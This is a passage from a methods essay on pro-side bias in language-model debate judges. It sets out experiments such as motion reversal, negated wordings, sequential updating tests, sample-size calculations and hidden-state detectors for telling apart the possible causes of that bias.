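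To reduce the effect of wording, they compare the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts that take opposite sides, and average the differences to find a direction associated with taking a side. They then run several versions of the model, each with a different amount of that direction added or subtracted, and combine the answers. They use several versions because the right correction varies from prompt to prompt. In their tests, this reduced the effect of wording and did at least as well as having several copies of the model debate, while using much less computation.

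The effect is real and can mislead people, but it isn't what Nickerson described. In the MSG example, the belief belongs to the user, so if anyone has confirmation bias, it is the person who asked only about the risks. The model may have no view on MSG, and its answer might be an attempt to supply what the user wanted. Kim and Torr accept that a one-sided answer is fine when the user really wants one side.

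Even this looser definition doesn't easily cover GPT-3.5's lean toward pro. Its instructions contained no motion, such as "Zoos should be closed", that it might have treated as the preferred answer, and the transcript gave it arguments for both answers. The definition would apply only if the speeches as a whole made pro's answer seem expected.

### What a looser definition is good for

There is still a reasonable case for using the term loosely. Psychologists can't observe beliefs directly either, and Wason worked from the numbers people proposed and the reasons they wrote down. Nickerson's definition doesn't require people to know that they are biased or to want a particular answer, so requiring either of a model would be unfair.

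A behavioural definition is also practical. Researchers can apply it to models whose internal workings are secret, and a developer who uses a judge to train other models has to deal with the extra pro verdicts whatever their cause. If rewording a question makes a model less accurate, its users need to know, even if psychologists would call the effect something else.

Lord and colleagues established what the students believed before showing them any evidence, then compared how students with opposite beliefs rated the same studies. Liu and colleagues' experiment has no equivalent of either step.

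The name also affects how people try to fix the problem. If they call it confirmation bias, they may ask the judge to consider the opposite view. That might help a judge that has committed itself to the motion, but it would do little for one that applies a different burden of proof from the voters, or one that prefers a particular label, a preference that changes more verdicts in close debates. The term "pro-side bias" describes GPT-3.5's lean without implying a cause or a remedy.

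## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Most explanations for GPT-3.5's lean towards the pro side predict different results if a researcher keeps the speeches but reverses the motion. If the judge favours Ana because she is on the pro side, she should lose that advantage when the motion becomes "Zoos should stay open". If it favours her because she argues well, or because it was already biased towards closing zoos, she should keep the advantage. No one appears to have published this test for a debate judge.

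### Reversing the motion

Let X be the speeches written for the pro side of the original motion, and Y the speeches written against it. Suppose a judge gives X 58% of verdicts when X is pro, and 50% when the reversed motion makes X con. Then:

content advantage = (58 + 50)/2 − 50 = 4 points

role effect = (58 − 50)/2 = 4 points

The content advantage is the advantage X keeps whichever side it is on. The role effect is what a side gains by being pro and loses by being con. A researcher who used only the original motion would see pro win 58% of the time and might report an eight-point lean toward pro, but four of those points would come from the speeches.

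Liu and colleagues' template leaves out the motion, so the new instructions have to state it. The speeches also have to avoid phrases such as "I support this motion", which would become false after the reversal.

The researcher should vary the motion, the labels, the places in the instructions and the speaking order independently of one another. With two options for each of the four, every debate has 16 versions. Speaking order can vary freely only if each debater writes a single speech without seeing the other's. That removes rebuttal, so a second experiment could use ordinary archived debates, keep their speaking order and reverse only the motion.

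If running all 16 versions costs too much, the researcher can run a random sample of them. Carro and colleagues faced a similar problem when several judges read one another's arguments in sequence, so they shuffled the order of the judges. They used each debate's identifier as the random seed, which made the order vary between debates but let anyone reproduce it.

Motion reversal also fixes a weakness of the double shuffle. The earlier hypothetical judge chose the better side in clear debates and the side labelled B in close ones. It gave pro 55% of the verdicts only because more of con's wins were close. Under motion reversal, X would win 55% as pro and 55% as con, so the measured role effect would correctly be zero.

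### A regression for the verdicts

A logistic regression can estimate all the effects together:

log-odds that X wins = *α* + *rR* + *bB* + *lL* + *pP* + *sS*

| Term | Value | What its coefficient measures |
|---|---|---|
| *α* | A separate number for each debate | How strong the judge finds X's speeches compared with Y's |
| *R* | +1 if X is pro, −1 if X is con | *r*: the role effect |
| *B* | The judge's log-odds, before reading, that X's conclusion is right | *b*: the pull of prior belief |
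| *L* | +1 if X has the label B, −1 if it has A | *l*: label bias |
| *P* | +1 if the instructions list X second, −1 if first | *p*: position bias |
| *S* | +1 if X speaks last, −1 if first | *s*: last-speaker bias |

Log-odds are useful here because a bias changes more verdicts in close debates than in one-sided ones. In the example, 58% is a log-odds of 0.32 and 50% is zero, so *α* and *r* are both about 0.16 if nothing else matters. Moving X from con to pro adds 0.32, which raises X's chance of winning from 50% to 58% in an even debate but only from 95% to 96% in a one-sided one.

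Because GPT-3.5's lean depended on the labels, a repeat should use both A/B and 1/−1 and let *r* differ between them.

With only one judge, the regression can't separate *α* from *B*. Each debate has one pair of speeches and the judge has one belief about its topic, so a strong case for closing zoos and a belief that they should close have the same effect. Reversing the motion doesn't help, because the strong case and the belief both stay with X. Several judges with different beliefs could read the same speeches, but they might also differ in taste. A better comparison would use two copies of one model trained towards opposite beliefs, as Zahraei and colleagues did with beliefs about an invented man.

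### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that X had a lead under the original motion.

| Explanation | Motion reversed | Motion hidden | Antonym instead of "not" | Belief measured beforehand | Base model compared with tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speeches differ | X keeps its lead | X keeps its lead | No difference | Belief adds nothing | Similar, unless tuning changed the judge's taste |
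| Acquiescence, or treating the motion as a hypothesis to confirm | Y, now pro, takes the lead | No lead, unless the judge infers the motion | No difference | Belief adds nothing | Stronger after tuning, if tuning rewarded agreement |
| Prior belief, or confirmation bias in its favour | X keeps its lead | X keeps its lead | No difference | Verdicts follow the belief | Changes as the belief changes |
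| The judge overlooks "not" | May look like a role effect or hide one | No effect | The error disappears | Errors may be commoner where belief is firm | Weaker after tuning, if comprehension improves |

The table omits the explanation that GPT-3.5 seemed to favour pro only because the voters had demanded more of pro. If that is right, GPT-3.5's own verdicts should show no role effect under motion reversal, which compares the judge with itself and doesn't need the voters. A judge that applies a burden of proof may still favour con in close debates, which can be a legitimate rule, but that rule wouldn't justify favouring pro.

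Hiding the motion from the judge is a useful check on the reversal. In the example, X should then win about 54% of verdicts, halfway between its results as pro and as con. If X still wins 58%, the judge may be inferring the original motion from the speeches.

Carro and colleagues measured belief by asking some of their judges about the specific claim before the debate. This may not work for policy questions, on which most of the models that Radharapu and colleagues tested called themselves neutral. Zahraei and colleagues got around such answers by asking how persuasive a claim was. GPT-4o-mini declined to say which of two groups was more moral, but it rated the bare claim that one group was moral 5 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the same claim about the other group 2. A researcher could get ratings for "Zoos should be closed" and "Zoos should stay open" in the same way. However, rating a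 claim resembles judging a debate, so some other bias could affect both and make belief look more important than it is.

Debates on invented subjects would be an easy supplement. Training can't have given a model a position on whether a fictional town should close its north bridge, although it may have given it one on bridges in general. If the role effect is as large in these debates as in real ones, specific prior beliefs probably don't cause it.

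The last column of the table concerns where a preference came from, whichever explanation describes it. OLMo and Tulu are the obvious candidates for comparing models before and after tuning. Since a base model may not follow instructions, the researcher could end the transcript with "The winner was speaker" and read the probabilities the model assigns to A and B. The researcher should first check that the model can do the task by having it pick the winners of some very one-sided debates. If the role effect appears only after tuning, cross-tuning, which swaps the tuning data between base models, could test whether the data or the base model determines the effect's direction.

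### When the judge misses the "not"

Adding "not" is the easiest way to reverse hundreds of motions, but models have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the ordinary question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The six open models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it.

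"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, so a model might assume the "not" is a mistake. Judges may misread "Zoos should not be closed" less often, but even a much lower error rate could spoil the experiment.

Suppose the judge has to answer "Pro" or "Con". It prefers X's speeches 70% of the time and has no role effect. Under the negated motion it overlooks "not" in a fifth of its verdicts, so it thinks X is still pro and gives the wrong word for the side it prefers. X's recorded share falls to

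0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62%.

The researcher would compare 70% with 62% and report a four-point role effect that doesn't exist. If the judge had preferred Y by the same margin, the false effect would have been four points towards con. The errors cancel across many debates if the judge prefers X and Y equally often, but they look like a pro lean if it usually prefers the speeches written for the original pro side.

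Asking for A or B avoids this mistake, because the judge can name its preferred speaker without knowing who is pro. But a missed "not" can hide a real role effect. If the judge that gives X 58% as pro and 50% as con overlooks a fifth of the negations, X's share as con rises to 51.6%, and the measured role effect shrinks from 4 points to 3.2. If it overlooks all of them, the role effect disappears and the content advantage appears to be 8 points.

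The remedy is to use letters and four wordings of each motion:

| | Plain | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| X is pro | Zoos should be closed | Zoos should not stay open |
| X is con | Zoos should stay open | Zoos should not be closed |

A real role effect should be about the same in both columns. If the judge overlooks "not", the effect will change direction in the negated column. It will also change direction if the judge favours speeches that share words with the motion, since Ana's speeches repeat the word "closed". Averaging the two columns cancels the preference for shared words. To check whether the judge misread the motion, the researcher can ask it in a separate conversation which speaker supports the motion. If it answers wrongly under any wording, the researcher should exclude every version of that debate, because excluding only some would change which speeches are compared.

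*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for questions about law, medicine and finance. Each question named either the right answer or a wrong one, in plain and negated forms, while the evidence stayed the same. A model that agrees with everything gets half of these questions right, and so does a model that knows every answer but ignores "not". The nine open models averaged between 52% and 61% on the yes/no questions, and none got every version of even one case right.

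Requiring a model to get every version of a case right is a strict standard when each case has more than 50. But the average scores are close enough to half that either ignoring negation or agreeing with everything could explain much of the result. The plain questions distinguish these failings, because only a model that agrees with everything gets them wrong. A debate experiment should also report results for plain and negated motions separately.

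### One speech at a time

To distinguish confirmation bias from simply voting for one's own opinion, which motion reversal can't do, a researcher can reveal the speeches one at a time and ask the judge after each how probable it is that Ana's conclusion is right. This works best with factual motions, because Bayes' rule applies to claims that can be true or false.

Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the conclusion is right than if it is wrong. Suppose the judge assigns Ana's conclusion a probability of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. It then receives either a speech for Ana with a likelihood ratio of 3 or an equally strong speech for Ben.

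| | Before | After the speech for Ana | After the speech for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 75% | 90% | 50% |
| Biased judge | 75% | 90% | 60% |

The biased judge looks fair if the researcher counts percentage points, since it moves 15 points either way. In log-odds, it moves 1.10 towards Ana but only 0.69 towards Ben, so it has given Ben's speech 63% of the weight it gave Ana's.

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) shows the need for such an adjustment. Models moved their estimates of a patient's risk 4.8 percentage points further after bad news than after matched good news when the evidence was subtle, and 19.7 points further when it was strong. A low risk has more room to rise than to fall, which contributed to the gap for subtle evidence. But the gap for moderate and strong evidence remained after the researchers corrected for this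 effect.

That remaining gap is a tendency to react more to bad news, which isn't confirmation bias. A debate judge could similarly react more to con speeches, whichever side it currently favoured. The experiment therefore needs to give speeches from both sides to judges leaning each way. Confirmation bias predicts that a speech, pro or con, will move judges leaning against its side less than judges already leaning towards it.

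The researcher can create those leanings with different opening speeches, then show every judge the same second speech, which should raise a new point. Even a fair judge should move less if the second speech repeats the opening. Since a speech is more likely to repeat points from its own side, this could hide confirmation bias. Using a note from a supposed expert to create the leanings would be riskier. The false expert note in *Grounded but Not Immune* lowered the judge's score from 0.99 to 0.70, but a second model that reviewed the case attributed the drop to excessive trust, which is different from defending one's own impression.

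Researchers can make equally strong speeches for each side by borrowing a method from *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), which reverses the direction of a study's finding and leaves every other detail unchanged. The paper also found that the same supporting study moved some models further when it came first. It measures belief in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. In one family of models, the largest order effect was about one deciban, enough to move an even judgment to 56%. Written reasoning reduced the effect by about half a deciban. A debate test that presents speeches in sequence would therefore have to vary their order.

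Existing experiments suggest that the test would find an effect. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) has models decide whether to convict over three rounds of evidence. The models discounted weak later evidence when it contradicted strong earlier evidence, and they still departed from Bayes' rule when told to follow it. *DERELAB* (2026), which tests how models revise conclusions when they learn of exceptions, reports significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Several models correctly said that new information weakened a conclusion, then answered "yes" when asked whether the conclusion still followed. In a debate, both answers could be consistent, since Ben's speech can weaken Ana's case without defeating it. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no avoids this ambiguity.

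*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that doesn't need matched evidence. If a model updates by Bayes' rule, its current belief shouldn't predict which way that belief will move next, because the model would already have taken any foreseeable change into account. The score is the slope from a regression of the change in belief on the earlier belief. A positive slope means the model tends to move further towards the side it already favours.

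One study tested six models on forecasts, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers, using a separate model to rate the belief expressed at each step. The score measured how strongly a model's current belief predicted the next change in that belief. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.10 for contested opinions, so if a model started 20 points more confident, its confidence would be expected to rise by about two points more at the next step. The models received no new outside evidence while they reasoned. A positive score could also come from cautious opening statements, since a model whose first estimate is 60% when its evidence supports 80% will predictably become more confident.

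This score would mislead in the experiment with matched speeches. A Bayesian judge at 75% expects to hear more evidence for Ana than for Ben, but the researcher provides equal amounts. The fair judge in the table ends at 90% or 50%, an average of 70%, so it predictably moves against its leaning. The biased judge ends at 90% or 60%, an average of 75%, so it would get a perfect score of zero. With matched speeches, researchers should compare the changes in log-odds.

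### How many debates?

A five-point lean requires a larger sample than most researchers have used. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a given difference. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Adapted to one judge and a test of 55% against 50%, the formula gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 780 independent verdicts,

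where 0.25 is the variance of a verdict that could equally well go either way. With one verdict on each of 52 debates, the size of Liu and colleagues' IQ2 sample, the smallest lean a researcher could reliably detect is

2.8 × √(0.25/52) ≈ 0.19, or 19 points.

Asking the judge about each of the 52 debates 15 times would produce 780 verdicts, but they wouldn't be independent. If GPT-4 prefers Ana's speeches, it will probably prefer them again on the next attempt. The repeats give a better estimate of its view of those 52 debates and no information about any others. If the correlation between verdicts on the same debate is 0.8, the 780 verdicts are worth only

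780 / (1 + 14 × 0.8) ≈ 64 independent ones.

Treating related answers as independent can make a result look far too precise. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The same problem arises when debates share a motion. A judge has only one opinion about closing zoos, so a hundred debates on that motion provide only one test of whether its opinions favour the pro side.

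Repeating a question reduces the part of the error that comes from the judge's inconsistency. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, six answers per question reduce the variance by 56%, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. If the judge answers with a single letter and doesn't reason first, the researcher can remove this error entirely by reading the probabilities the judge assigns to A and B.

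Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of zero, a judge that would otherwise choose X 60% of the time always chooses X. Its answers look consistent, but the differences between debates grow and the average may shift.

Motion reversal needs fewer debates because each debate is compared with itself. In the running example, X's share falls from 58% to 50%. Suppose the reversal moves 14% of verdicts away from X and 6% towards it. The experiment would then need about 240 debates, by Miller's formula for paired comparisons. Using different debates for the two motions would take about 600 for each motion. Showing all 16 versions of each of the 240 debates would produce 3,840 verdicts, but the analysis should still treat the sample size as 240 debates. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does the calculations for paired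 and repeated answers.

### Judgment and expression inside the model

A reversed question may change a model's judgment or only make it express the judgment badly. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, tried to separate these by looking inside open models. They used the hidden state, the list of numbers a model has computed just before it answers. Their method has four steps:

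1. They ask "Is the proposed answer correct?" about many answers and average the hidden states separately for the right and wrong ones. The difference between the averages is a direction that works as a detector of correctness.
2. They show the model the same material under two different instructions and subtract one hidden state from the other. The material hasn't changed, so the difference reflects the instructions.
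3. They repeat this for many inputs and find the few directions in which the differences mostly lie, typically about eight. They call these the expression subspace.
4. They remove those directions from the detector. What is left should respond to the judgment and ignore how the model has to express it.

Only the first step requires knowing which answers were right. If *w* is the detector and the columns of *E* are the directions to remove, the new detector is (*I* − *EE*ᵀ)*w*.

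The researchers measured how often a detector scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The original detector scored 0.815 on the ordinary question. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the detector's score fell to 0.650, and the model's own answers scored 0.665. Removing the expression subspace raised the detector's score to 0.802, almost as good as the 0.805 of a detector fitted to the negated question. The researchers found the subspace without using the negated correctness question, though they did use negated questions from two other tasks.

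They also trained a detector on the model's own ordinary answers, then looked at cases where the model contradicted itself under negation. After they removed the expression subspace, the detector still predicted the ordinary answer with a score of 0.953. This suggests that the original judgment was usually still present inside the model but didn't reach its output. Results from the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, support this too. Halfway through, the original detector worked about equally well for the ordinary and negated questions, and it failed for the negated one only in the later layers.

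For a debate judge, a researcher could build the detector from questions about who won, find the expression subspace by asking who lost and by changing the labels, and then remove that subspace from the detector. If X won fewer verdicts when the motion made it the con side, but the cleaned detector gave it the same score, the role effect would probably come from how the judge expressed its decision. If the detector's score fell too, the motion would have affected the judgment itself.

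The researcher needs to find the subspace without using the reversed motions, because the method removes whatever changes consistently between instructions and so might remove the role effect the experiment is meant to detect. A clean detector also wouldn't show why the judge preferred X, since belief and good argument could both raise its score.

So far, Jang and colleagues have tested yes-or-no judgments and short answers in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Judging a long debate may work differently. The method also requires access to hidden states, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so researchers can't use it to determine what happened in the original experiment.

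### What averaging over reversals corrects

Developers can correct for pro-side bias without knowing its cause by judging every debate under both motions and averaging the results. In the running example, X wins 58% and 50%, and the average of 54% no longer depends on which side was pro. Averaging cancels the effects of acquiescence and of any tendency to try to confirm the motion, provided that being pro helps X as much as it helps Y. A stricter rule would count a win only when X or Y wins under both motions, and call the other debates ties. Developers could then see which verdicts depended on the wording.

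Averaging over both motions leaves the four-point content advantage, which may be deserved. It may also come from the judge's bias about zoos or towards long speeches, because these biases favour the same speaker under both motions. Averaging also doesn't remove last-speaker bias unless the speaking order varies.

Even errors that favour neither side distort the total. Suppose X deserves to win 60% of debates and the averaged judge is wrong 16% of the time in each direction. It will give X

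0.60 × 0.84 + 0.40 × 0.16 = 56.8%.

Lee and colleagues, whose formula for a judge's share of verdicts this is, also run it backwards. If the judge is right in a share *q*₁ of the debates X deserved to win and *q*₀ of the debates Y deserved to win, the corrected share is

(observed share + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) = (0.568 + 0.84 − 1) / 0.68 = 60%.

Estimating *q*₀ and *q*₁ requires debates that people have already judged. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled cases were enough for a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten points. The correction adjusts only the total, so it can't identify which verdicts were wrong, and any bias in the human labels carries over into the corrected total.
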